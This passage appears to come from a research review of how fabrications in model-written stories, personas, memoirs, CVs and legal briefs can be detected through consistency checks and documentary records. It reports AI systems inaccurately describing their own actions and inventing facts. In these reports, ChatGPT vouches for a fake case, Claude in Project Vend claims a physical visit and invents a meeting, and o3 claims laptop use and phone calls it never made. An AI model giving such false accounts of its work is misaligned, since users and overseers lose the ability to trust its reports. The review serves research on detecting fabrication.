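| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Real people scored 0.94 on non-contradiction, or about three contradictory answers each. Five of the eight groups scored higher. Someone who took contradictions as a sign of fabrication would therefore have suspected the real people before most of the imaginary ones. The differences are small compared with the variation within groups, and they depend on Gemini's judgment of what counts as a contradiction. Even so, the results don't support the idea that real people contradict themselves less.

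Evasive and irrelevant answers explain some of the high scores. Consistent LLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues trained to stay in character, gave a substantive answer to only one question in five, so it made few statements that could conflict. Dividing the share of contradictory answers by the share of substantive ones roughly corrects for this. The result is 7% for real people and 20% for Consistent LLM, but only 3% to 5% for the other four groups that beat the human score.

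The correction is incomplete, because someone who has made fewer statements also has fewer to contradict. It also fails for OpenCharacter, where 46% of answers were contradictory but only 11% were substantive, so many of the contradictions must have come from irrelevant answers. But evasion probably doesn't explain all of the advantage of the groups with written profiles. These agents could refer to a description and see their earlier answers, while the real people had to rely on memory.

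The combined ranking of the two measures puts real people first, but it counts every evasion as a failure. That makes sense for a researcher who wants a substitute for a survey participant, while someone trying to prevent fabrications may prefer a persona that says "I don't know" to one that invents a wedding date.

The web search, an external check, showed a similar pattern. Twin 2K 500 and Consistent LLM had almost no claims refuted, but they gave checkable facts in fewer than one answer in five, compared with about half for real people. Character.ai gave checkable facts most often and had more of them refuted than real people did. One persona gave a web address for a tour company, but the researchers found no such site.

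Most groups repeated their first ten answers about as well as real people, who lost some points for replies such as "I already answered that". But three groups did much worse, even though their earlier answers were still in the conversation. One persona's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944.

The researchers also asked the ten questions again in a new conversation. Agreement with the original answers ranged from 0.31 for Consistent LLM to 0.92 for DeepPersona. Removing randomness and changing the order of the questions did not reliably improve agreement, which fell to 0.15 for Consistent LLM. Repeating questions in a new conversation can therefore expose an unstable identity, but a detailed profile makes an imaginary person's answers almost as easy to repeat as a real person's.

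### What research on human liars found

Psychologists have found a similar problem with human testimony. In 1999, Granhag and Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis, which holds that liars prepare a story and try to repeat it because they expect interviewers to treat changes as suspicious. People telling the truth reconstruct the event from memory each time, so they leave out some details and add others. If this is right, small changes between interviews are not evidence of lying.

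Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) interviewed each member of 20 pairs twice. Half the pairs gave a true alibi and half a fabricated one. Individual liars were as consistent over time as individual truth tellers, and the members of lying pairs agreed with each other more than the members of truthful pairs did. Truth tellers also added more new details. These results contradict what many professional lie catchers believe. The wider research reviewed by Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag in *The Inconsistent Suspect* (2014) also suggests that liars are at least as consistent as truth tellers.

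Agrawal and colleagues cite that review as inspiration for their indirect questions, but models resemble suspects only in part. A liar remembers the story between interviews, while a model in a new conversation without the biography has nothing to repeat, which is why semantic entropy could detect so many invented people. A model that can see its biography or a written profile is more like a well-rehearsed liar. If two conversations both contain the profile, agreement between their answers is weak evidence that the answers are true, as it would be for two suspects who had agreed on an alibi.

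People's truthful answers also differ from one telling to the next. A model doesn't remember Marie Curie's life the way a witness remembers an evening, and its answer to a well-known question, such as her year of birth, rarely changes. If its answers to such a question differ between new conversations, that is a better warning sign than inconsistency in a person's answers. When a model has edited a real person's account, such as a diary or an interview, the research on testimony applies more directly, and a checker should expect some honest discrepancies.

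Interviewers have looked for ways to make rehearsal less useful. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) designed a series of interviews to overcome the repeat strategy. They also describe earlier experiments in which liars had to both describe and draw the layout of a room or restaurant, so that interviewers could compare the two. A checker could similarly ask a model for Marlow's age at each event in one conversation and for the dates in another. A program could then subtract her birth year from each date and compare the results with the ages the model gave.

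## How often generated narratives contradict themselves

Questioning a model about Edith Marlow requires access to the model. A reader who has only the finished text can check it for internal consistency, but that check can catch at most the share of fabrications that contradict themselves.

Most of the available counts of contradictions come from fiction. Writing a story, like fabricating, requires inventing people and events and keeping them consistent with the text so far. Stories aren't fabrications in the sense used here, though, because nobody presents them as fact.

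### Two thousand long stories

In March 2026, Li and colleagues published ConStory-Bench, the 2,000 prompts used to generate the stories in *Lost in Stories*. Each prompt asks for 8,000 to 10,000 words. The model gets only a minimal plot in 751 of them. The others ask it to continue an opening (432), expand an outline (422) or write the middle between a given beginning and ending (395).

The checker, which runs on o4-mini, has four stages.

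1. It scans the story five times, once for each category of error, and extracts passages that might conflict.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reasoning.
4. It puts the results into a standard report.

The five categories cover 19 types of error: six of timeline and plot, four of characterisation, and three each of world-building, factual detail and style. Since longer stories offer more chances for error, Li and colleagues report errors per 10,000 words. The last column of the table converts the timeline-and-plot rate into the average amount of text per detected error.

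| Model | Average words per story | All errors per 10,000 words | Timeline and plot errors per 10,000 words | Words per timeline or plot error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 417,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.128 | 78,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.541 | 0.129 | 78,000 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.440 | 23,000 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 3.447 | 1.050 | 9,500 |

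GPT-5 averaged 0.022 detected timeline or plot errors per story. The checker therefore found such errors in at most about 2% of its stories, even though the model had made up nearly everything in them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of stories is at most 11%.

Only three of the category's six types concern time: conflicting dates or seasons, conflicting durations, and people in two places at once. The other three are effects without causes, causes that don't fit their effects, and plot elements that the story abandons, which are not contradictions. The checker looks for impossible ages and some impossible sequences of dates under a different category, factual detail, as "quantitative mismatches". The rates therefore include errors that a date checker would ignore and leave out some that it would catch.

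In one typical timeline error, a box of books is labelled "Donations – 1983", but a character remembers her grandmother giving the books away when the character was in middle school, in the late 1970s.

### How far the counts depend on the checker

In the test with planted errors described earlier, this checker found 60% of the timeline errors, and 82% of its timeline flags were correct. Adjusting for both would multiply the timeline error rates by about 1.4 (0.82/0.60), which gives GPT-5 one timeline error per 306,000 words. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

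Li and colleagues also compared the checker with two professional web novelists, who found only 20% of the planted temporal errors. This comparison favors the checker because the writers were paid a dollar per story and went through all 200 in two days. If the stories were as long as those the same model wrote for the benchmark, each writer would have had to read about 540,000 words a day, which would take 36 hours at 250 words a minute.

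Some of the checker's alarms are doubtful too. In one published example, a narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker interpreted the first statement as ten years of hitchhiking. But it only means that he started around 1990, so the two statements agree if the scene takes place in 1996.

A different checker can produce very different error rates. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used 100 of the ConStory-Bench prompts with two newer models and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge the stories. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote stories of about 10,000 words in one go, the judge flagged 3.10 timeline and plot errors per 10,000 words, about 130 times the rate for GPT-5 in the earlier study. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 3.30. Roughly half of these errors (1.48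 and 1.53 per 10,000 words) belonged to the three types that concern time.

Newer models are probably not a hundred times worse. Part of the gap comes from the counting rule. According to Wan and Chen, the published code for ConStory-Bench counts the types of error in a story, so two errors of the same type count as one. Applying that rule to all of Luna's errors lowers its total from 7.96 to 5.43 per 10,000 words. The judge and its instructions probably matter more. In a trial on 20 stories, Wan and Chen instructed the judge to report only errors after a marker in the text. The judge found about 38% of the errors that the researchers confirmed by hand when the text had no marker, and about 91% when a marker came before the first chapter. Its precision stayed about the same.

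The newer judge reported all 120 blatant contradictions that Wan and Chen planted, even when the conflicting statements were about 100,000 words apart, but it also overcounts. It reported a contradiction in 6 of 24 consistent control pairs and filed each planted contradiction under about four types on average. The two studies have no model in common, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the checkers. The earlier rates are best read as covering only the errors that o4-mini noticed.

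### Where contradictions appear

In ConStory-Bench, conflicting dates tend to be far apart. On average, the first statement comes 23% of the way through the story and the conflicting one 49% of the way through, with a gap of 30% of the story's length, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. A checker that reads one page at a time would therefore miss most date errors. Confusions of narrative perspective, such as a switch from "she" to "I", have an average gap of only 5%.

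Li and colleagues conclude that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story. The average positions alone don't establish this, because errors spread evenly through a story would also have an average position of 50%. Figures for individual models can rest on very few cases. GPT-5's conflicting dates appear 91% of the way through on average, but its error rate implies only about 43 timeline and plot errors in 1,990 stories, and conflicting dates are just one of the six types counted.

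The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, though the correlation was stronger for some models (0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) than for others (0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Since the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the text, either the models avoid most of them or the checker misses more of them in longer stories. Wan and Chen found evidence for the second explanation. Given complete stories by an early version of their system, their judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000.

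Errors also tend to occur where the model is less certain of its next word. Li and colleagues measured this uncertainty with the entropy formula from the birth-year example, applied to the probabilities of the next token instead of the spread of complete answers. For Qwen3-4B, average entropy was 1.28 bits in passages with errors and 1.07 bits in the whole text, a difference of 19%. For Qwen3-30B, the difference was 12%.

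The researchers suggest using high entropy as a signal to recheck a passage. However, they compared the errors with all the other text, not with correct statements of the same kind. A year or a name is usually harder to predict than the words around it, whether or not it is right, and this could explain some of the difference. They also don't report how many false alarms this would raise. A reader who has only the text can't measure its entropy.

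### Keeping a record while writing

One way for a writing system to avoid contradictions is to keep notes. Wan and Chen's system, NstAgent, first plans the chapters and then writes them one at a time. It keeps a record, which they call the narrative state, with three parts:

- a description of each character's current situation, including location, goals, relationships, possessions and what the character knows
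- past events that may matter later and are not in the plan
- promises the story still has to keep, such as an unexplained clue.

The model sees the plan and this record but not the earlier chapters, which it can search or reread. After each chapter, it updates the record by replacing the descriptions of characters who have changed, adding new events and removing story promises that have been fulfilled.

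Wan and Chen compared this with a system that rewrites a summary of the whole story after every chapter. To keep the counts comparable, they looked for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story, but let the judge use all the earlier text as evidence.

| Model and target length | All errors per 10,000 words: summary | All errors: record | Timeline and plot errors: summary | Timeline and plot errors: record |
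|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000 words | 9.17 | 6.39 | 2.98 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 words | 11.82 | 7.24 | 3.55 | 2.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 words | 6.65 | 6.83 | 2.52 | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words | 9.37 | 7.22 | 3.54 | 2.97 |

At 100,000 words, the record reduced all errors by 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna. At 10,000 words, it made no significant difference for Luna, probably because a summary can still hold most of what matters.

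Two versions of one novel differ in how consistently they date a character's birth. The plot concerns a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so characters often state when they were born. In the version written from summaries, Dr Vale says in one chapter that she was born in 1961, but a later summary gives "approximately 1963", and near the end of the novel her date of birth is 6 February 1963. In NstAgent's version, she says she was born in 1969, and her character record repeats that year from then on.

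The record can also preserve a mistake. In a shorter story, NstAgent called a bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Haldane in a later one. The new name went into the record and the old one never appeared again, so only a reader who remembers the first chapter can notice the change.

Access to the earlier text seems to have done more to prevent time errors than the record did. Wan and Chen removed each in turn from a system that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write 20,000-word stories. Without the record, the three types of error that concern time stayed at about the same rate (1.33 per 10,000 words, compared with 1.36 for the full system), while abandoned plots and faulty causes became more common. Without the ability to search, reread and correct earlier chapters, the rate of time errors rose to 1.63. They did not test whether these differences between error types were statistically significant.

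If a similar system wrote Marlow's biography, it could look up her death in 1932 before dating her memoir and so produce a coherent fabrication. Training can also make fabrications more consistent. When Wan and Chen trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B with a reward based partly on consistency, its errors fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words. The share of fabrications that contradict themselves may therefore shrink as writing systems improve.

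### Contradictions in invented personas

Researchers who use chatbots as stand-ins for survey participants often give each one a first-person life story. These stories resemble biographies more closely than novels do. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) counted contradictions in three sets of such texts. Llama 3 70B invented the first set freely. Gemma 3 27B wrote the second from the posts of real users of the social network Bluesky. People wrote the third, whose descriptions are much shorter. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

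| Personas | Average words | Share with a contradiction | Contradictions per persona | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented freely | 377 | 63% | 0.959 | 25 |
| Based on real posts | 311 | 18% | 0.221 | 7 |
| Written by people | 33 | 4% | 0.047 | 14 |

The paper gives the first two shares as 0.63% and 0.18%, but 0.63 must be a proportion (63%), because the personas could not otherwise average nearly one contradiction each.

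Descriptions written by people contain the fewest contradictions, but they are only about a tenth as long. Per word, they contain twice as many contradictions as the personas based on posts. Comparing the two machine-written sets is fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using real posts, because the sets came from different models, and the freely invented personas were generated with high randomness while the others were generated with very low randomness.

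Gemini 2.5 Flash found contradictions in 63% of invented lives. That rate would make an internal check a powerful test, but the model agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, and many of its findings may not be real contradictions. In one published example, a man born into a wealthy family wants to help his immigrant parents with their living expenses, but the family could have lost its money. Another persona says that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time. The films appeared 30 years apart, but nothing else in the text contradicts the claim, so catching the error requires general knowledge.

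Rahimzadeh and colleagues also checked 250 of the personas based on posts against the posts themselves. Depending on how many posts the model had, 25% to 42% of a persona's claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the posts. Unsupported claims, which are not necessarily false, were much more common than contradictions. Fewer than one persona in five contained a contradiction.

### From stories to biographies, CVs and clinical notes

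A false biography is usually much shorter than these stories. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, the share of texts with at least one would be

1 − e^(−words × rate / 10,000).

For a text of 1,000 words, the timeline and plot rates give these shares:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | 1,000-word texts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.024 | 0.2% |
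| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.128 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.10 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.30 | 28% |

The last two rows use Wan and Chen's more sensitive judge. Counting only the three time-related types of error would lower their rates to about 14%. The most an internal check could catch might therefore be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to more than 10%, depending mostly on which study is more accurate.

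Conflicting dates are closer together in a short biography than in a story, which should make them easier for the model to avoid. But biographies also contain more dates for their length, which gives the model more chances to contradict itself. The account of Marlow's life has seven dates and ages in 61 words, while a story can run for pages without one. Neither story study reports contradictions per dated statement, a rate that would carry over to biographies better than a rate per word. Unlike biographers, novelists also contradict themselves on purpose, for instance with an unreliable narrator, and ConStory-Bench counts this as an error.

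Direct counts of impossible dates or ages in generated biographies, CVs or clinical notes are hard to find. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) come closest in *Grounded Optimization*. They had three small models rewrite 25 invented CVs to suit job advertisements, then counted the technologies the models added to jobs that had ended before those technologies existed. An example would be adding LangChain, a programming tool released in late 2022, to a job that ended in March 2021. GPT-4.1-nano made 7 such errors, Llama 3.1 8B made 19 and GPT-4o-mini made 20, or between 0.3 and 0.8 per CV.

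These rates are high partly because the researchers designed the advertisements to provoke errors, for instance by asking for recent AI skills. Finding the errors also requires a table of release dates, so the check counts as internal only if general knowledge is allowed. The errors were also easy to prevent. With release dates in the prompt and several other safeguards, each model made only one error. Indukuri and Agrawal consider invented achievements, such as a 90% improvement in speed, the hardest errors to detect, because they look plausible and only the candidate's real work history can refute them.

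Studies of clinical notes measure related problems. In *CliniCIRCA*, human reviewers found at least one temporal error in 50 of 52 model-built patient timelines, but the errors were wrong labels for when something happened, not contradictions within a timeline. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports that models sometimes made up names and dates where these had been removed from the original notes. For *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), two physicians each reviewed 20 generated notes. One found no clinical problems in 45% of the notes and mentioned conflicting medications among the problems in the rest.

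Developers of artificial records often check the dates. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) describe 70 imaginary hospital patients with 20 to 50 notes each. Their program calculates the share of patients whose events are all in chronological order, but they do not publish the result. The program checks only time stamps, so it would miss an impossible age in the text of a note. They also found that GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, a pattern that is visible only when comparing many patients.

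For *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote CVs for imaginary job seekers. A program checked the timelines for consistency, and each model rated the other's CVs for realism and internal consistency. CVs that scored below 4 out of 5 were rewritten. Someone faking a CV to deceive an employer could use the same procedure, which would leave few inconsistencies for a timeline check to catch.

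## Fabrications compared with a documented record

Once someone has used documents to show that a text is fabricated, a researcher can test whether an internal check would have caught it. Famous cases probably make internal checks look better than they are, because fabrications with obvious contradictions are more likely to be exposed and so become famous. Auditing a whole text, including the pages nobody suspected, avoids this problem.

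### A year of invented memories

In the summer of 2025, Renze used ChatGPT to draft a gift book about her life, with a first-person entry of about 540 words for every day of the year. GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high wrote most or all of the entries. For each entry, the model received a template, two sample entries with some facts about her, and a quotation for the day. As far as the surviving logs show, it did not receive her memoirs or other records.

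In July 2026, software agents running on Claude compared the main scene of each entry with those records, which included two memoirs, her published writing and her talks. The agents gave each scene one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record confirms the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real setting or person, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
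| Unverified | Nothing in the record supports the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim about her life is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Of the 366 entries, 354 (96.7%) had no confirmed scene. Most of the 12 confirmed scenes concern her public career or stories she has told for years, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee.

The largest group of fabrications places invented events in real settings. Renze worked at Evernote and lived on a sailboat in Mexico, and the models built scenes around facts like these. The true parts make the invented ones more believable. In more extreme cases, the models invented children, ocean voyages and a conference speech in Antarctica for her.

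The 19 contradicted entries conflict with documents about Renze, not necessarily with themselves or each other. She did not count self-contradictions, so the audit doesn't show how many entries an internal check would have caught, which could be more or fewer than 19. None of her short descriptions of the 19 contains anything impossible. For example, one entry mentions a trip to Disney "with the kids", which a reader could recognize as false only by knowing that Renze has no children.

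Answering the question would require the full entries. Renze has not published them, because they contain false claims about a named person, but she offers them on request. The most promising test would be comparing the entries with each other. A model writing one entry may not have the others available, and 366 entries make 66,795 pairs that could conflict.

### Two car accidents

One entry describes a car accident that nearly killed Renze when she was a teenager, and the record confirms it. Three other entries describe or imply an accident that never happened, in which a car hit her when she was an adult. In one of these, she lies in a hospital bed, unsure whether she will walk again.

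Both accidents could have happened to the same person, since surviving one doesn't prevent another and their timing doesn't conflict. A solver would accept a life with either accident, both or neither, so internal checks can't be used to determine which one is real.

Counting mentions would favour the wrong accident, since the invented one appears more often. Renze found that several falsehoods recurred across months. The entries came from the same few models and similar prompts, so their agreement is not independent evidence that an accident happened, though a reader of the whole book could easily take a recurring one for an established fact. Asking a model about the accidents in new conversations probably wouldn't show which was real either. If it had never learned about her private life, its answers could vary as much for the real accident as for the invented one.

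Even the audit needed help here. Renze herself had to rule on whether the accident happened in her childhood or in adulthood.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Renze judged only four points herself, and Claude judged the rest. An earlier version of her paper wrongly described Claude's verdicts as human work. Claude was wrong at least once, when it flagged claims about her education that she confirmed were true.

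Two other model raters, from a different family, each re-rated a random sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the original ratings on whether a scene was verified in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases. High agreement was easy to reach because so few scenes were verified. A rater who never answered "verified" would have scored the same on both samples, and one of the two raters never gave that answer.

Agreement on all four verdicts was lower, at 63.3% and 81.7%. Most disagreements were about whether a scene had a real setting. One entry reads, "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." The original rater called this unverified because the hours aren't in the record, while the other two called it weak because the job was real. The count of contradicted entries is also uncertain. In one sample, the original rater found two contradicted entries and the new rater found six, but they agreed on only one.

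An unverified scene may still be true, since nobody documents every dinner and conversation. But if the models had no information about a private event, they could have described it correctly only by luck. The study covers only one person's life, so its percentages don't estimate how often models invent memories for other people.

### The same entries from newer models

In August 2026, Renze had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 use the original template, samples and quotations to write new entries for 60 of the days. GPT-5.4 also wrote a second set with excerpts from her memoirs and other writing, under instructions to use only confirmed material and to say when it lacked information. Model raters then judged all the entries without being told which model had written them.

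| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | No verified scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with source material | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

The prompt asked for a personal story but supplied almost no personal information, so a model had to invent a story or leave it out. The two 100% figures therefore apply to this kind of request and are weak evidence of how often the models invent things in ordinary use.

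The 83.3% figure may exaggerate how badly the model did with source material. The raters had to label an entry "unverified" if it contained nothing checkable, so an entry that followed the instructions and left out the anecdote would have counted as a failure. The excerpts were also short, and some may have contained no usable memory, because a program chose at most six three-line passages by matching words in the day's quotation.

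The raters also saw only excerpts, chosen by matching words in the entry. This could explain why they marked no entries as contradicted, although the first audit had found two among the same 60 days.

Source material also increased the number of unconfirmed entries that placed an unsupported scene in a real setting, from 1 to 26. Such entries may be harder to catch than generic ones, because a model given the true facts can make its inventions fit them.

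### A court decision with two plaintiffs

The best-known legal fabrication by a language model contradicted itself. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), federal judge Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, first describes a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, but the text later refers to his Chapter 13 bankruptcy, a different type, without explaining the change.

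This example breaks the identity constraint, under which a case should keep the same plaintiff and claim unless the text explains a change. The constraint is soft because lawsuits can have several plaintiffs, and American law allows some debtors to switch from Chapter 7 to Chapter 13. At the hearing, Castel confronted Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, with the change in the story. Schwartz said he had thought the confusion came from excerpts drawn from different parts of the case (Fortune, 2023).

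Failed searches for the cited decisions, rather than the contradiction, exposed the fabrication. In March 2023, lawyers for the airline Avianca told the court that they couldn't find most of the decisions cited against them. The court also searched and couldn't find several. Schwartz's side submitted the text of *Varghese* only on 25 April, after the court ordered it to produce the decisions, so until then neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court had a full story to check. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the submission, could have read it first. Castel wrote that the opening passages alone would have revealed that it was "internally inconsistent and nonsensical".

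Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when and why he had asked, which Castel treated as evidence of bad faith.

A check of the dates alone would have missed most of the inventions. *Varghese*, dated 2019, cites six other decisions that don't exist as cited, but their dates range from 1977 to 2014, so all six could be precedents for it. Another invented decision, *Miller v. United Airlines*, dated 1999, mentions a real 1991 plane crash and a December 1992 bankruptcy filing by United. Those dates are also in a possible order, but United didn't file for bankruptcy until 2002.

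Castel examined three of the invented decisions in detail. The third, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, does break a rule about time, because it cites itself as a precedent and a precedent must be older than the decision that relies on it. A program could have caught this by comparing the case's name and citation with those of the cases it cites.

### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Models also invent things about themselves. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions described it as a "digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs, a partner company, could do physical work for it.

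On 31 March 2025, the model described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. An Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed. That night, the model claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its contract with Andon Labs. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything.

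The claimed visit and delivery break a hard constraint, because a program has no body. A checker could have caught both from the model's instructions and messages, without any record of what happened that day. The claimed conversation with Sarah was possible, because the model did exchange messages with Andon Labs, so only someone who knew the staff could reject it. People noticed the problem first in both cases.

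The model then wrote notes describing a meeting with Anthropic's security team, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but the story fitted the date, 1 April, and explained the model's earlier claims. With this explanation included, the whole account would have scored as more consistent in an internal check, even though it now contained another fabrication.

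A later report on the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, describes several new mistakes but no further claim to be human. This is only weak evidence that newer models have stopped making such claims, because the report describes only selected incidents.

### What a model can claim about itself

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, made similar claims. Testers at Transluce, a research organisation, found that it claimed to have used its own laptop. In another conversation, it said it had spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. It also told a user looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal that it had made several phone calls, though only eight seconds had passed.

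All of these except the phone calls would be ordinary claims for a person to make. o3 may make them because it learned from text written by people, who do have laptops and weekends, or because training rewarded it for describing work it hadn't done. A checker that tests only whether a claim is plausible for a person will accept the one about the laptop, so it first has to establish who "I" refers to. In Renze's book, "I" is a woman who can own a laptop, but when a chatbot describes how it produced an answer, "I" is a program, and the checker has to test the claim against what a program can do.

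| Claim by a model | What could rule it out | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| It delivered a parcel in person | A program has no body | General knowledge |
| It tested code on its own laptop | A model has no possessions and can run code only with tools that people connect to it | General knowledge |
| It met someone in 2010 | The model did not exist yet | The model's release date |
| It spent a weekend reading | The reply took seconds | The times of the messages |
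| It phoned a café | It had no way to make calls, or too little time | A list of its tools, or the times of the messages |
| It ran some code | It did not use the tool for running code | A log of its actions |

The first two claims are impossible for any language model, so an internal check can reject them. The others depend on facts about a particular model or conversation, so they may need an external check. A claim to have run code is the hardest to judge from the text, because many chatbots can run code, and a false report of a successful test may look exactly like a true one.

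A user is unlikely to believe that o3 owns a laptop but may still trust the result of a test it claims to have run on one. An impossible detail is therefore a useful warning that the plausible claims around it may also be false. In this case too, people noticed the problem, and the testers had set out to examine what the model said about its own actions. Another user found that o3 had invented pleasant details about Airbnb hosts, which it admitted when questioned. An internal consistency check would not have caught those details because nothing in them was impossible or contradictory.

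### Model judges with a list of known errors

People can also test models against what they know about their own lives. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked roughly 30 models to write his biography and marked the errors. He is a computer scientist in Stockholm and is not widely known. Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20B at least ten. Length probably explains some of the difference, since gpt-oss-20B wrote the longest answer, about eight times as long as the shortest, an error-free one from GPT-5-nano.

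Many of the errors would pass an internal check. GPT-4 dated Monperrus's birth to 1978 and his doctorate to 2009, when the right years are 1981 and 2008. The wrong dates make him 30 or 31 at his doctorate instead of 26 or 27, but either age is ordinary. Other models gave him the wrong doctoral supervisor or a research post at a university where he had never worked, and neither detail would look unusual in an academic career.

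Comparing models would have exposed some of these errors but not others. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 and others to 2009, which would have signaled an error. But GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20B, both from OpenAI, both gave 1978 as his year of birth.

Monperrus then tested whether models could mark the biographies. Each of the five judges received a biography and a list of the false statements he had found across all the biographies, and had to report which of these statements the biography contained. He did not give the judges the true facts of his life.

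| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

This task mostly requires matching statements. A judge given only the true facts would have to work out which claims conflict with them, and an internal check has neither the true facts nor a list of errors. The models would therefore probably score lower if they had to find the errors themselves. Even so, about a third of GPT-5.2's alarms did not match an error that Monperrus marked in that biography.

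The method also can't find an error missing from the list. If a new model gave Monperrus's year of birth as 1979, a judge that followed its instructions would not report it. Giving the judge his real date of birth would solve that problem, but Monperrus did not test this. A good score as a judge also doesn't mean that a model knows the facts. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote its own biography of Monperrus, it made four errors, including dating his doctorate to 2007.
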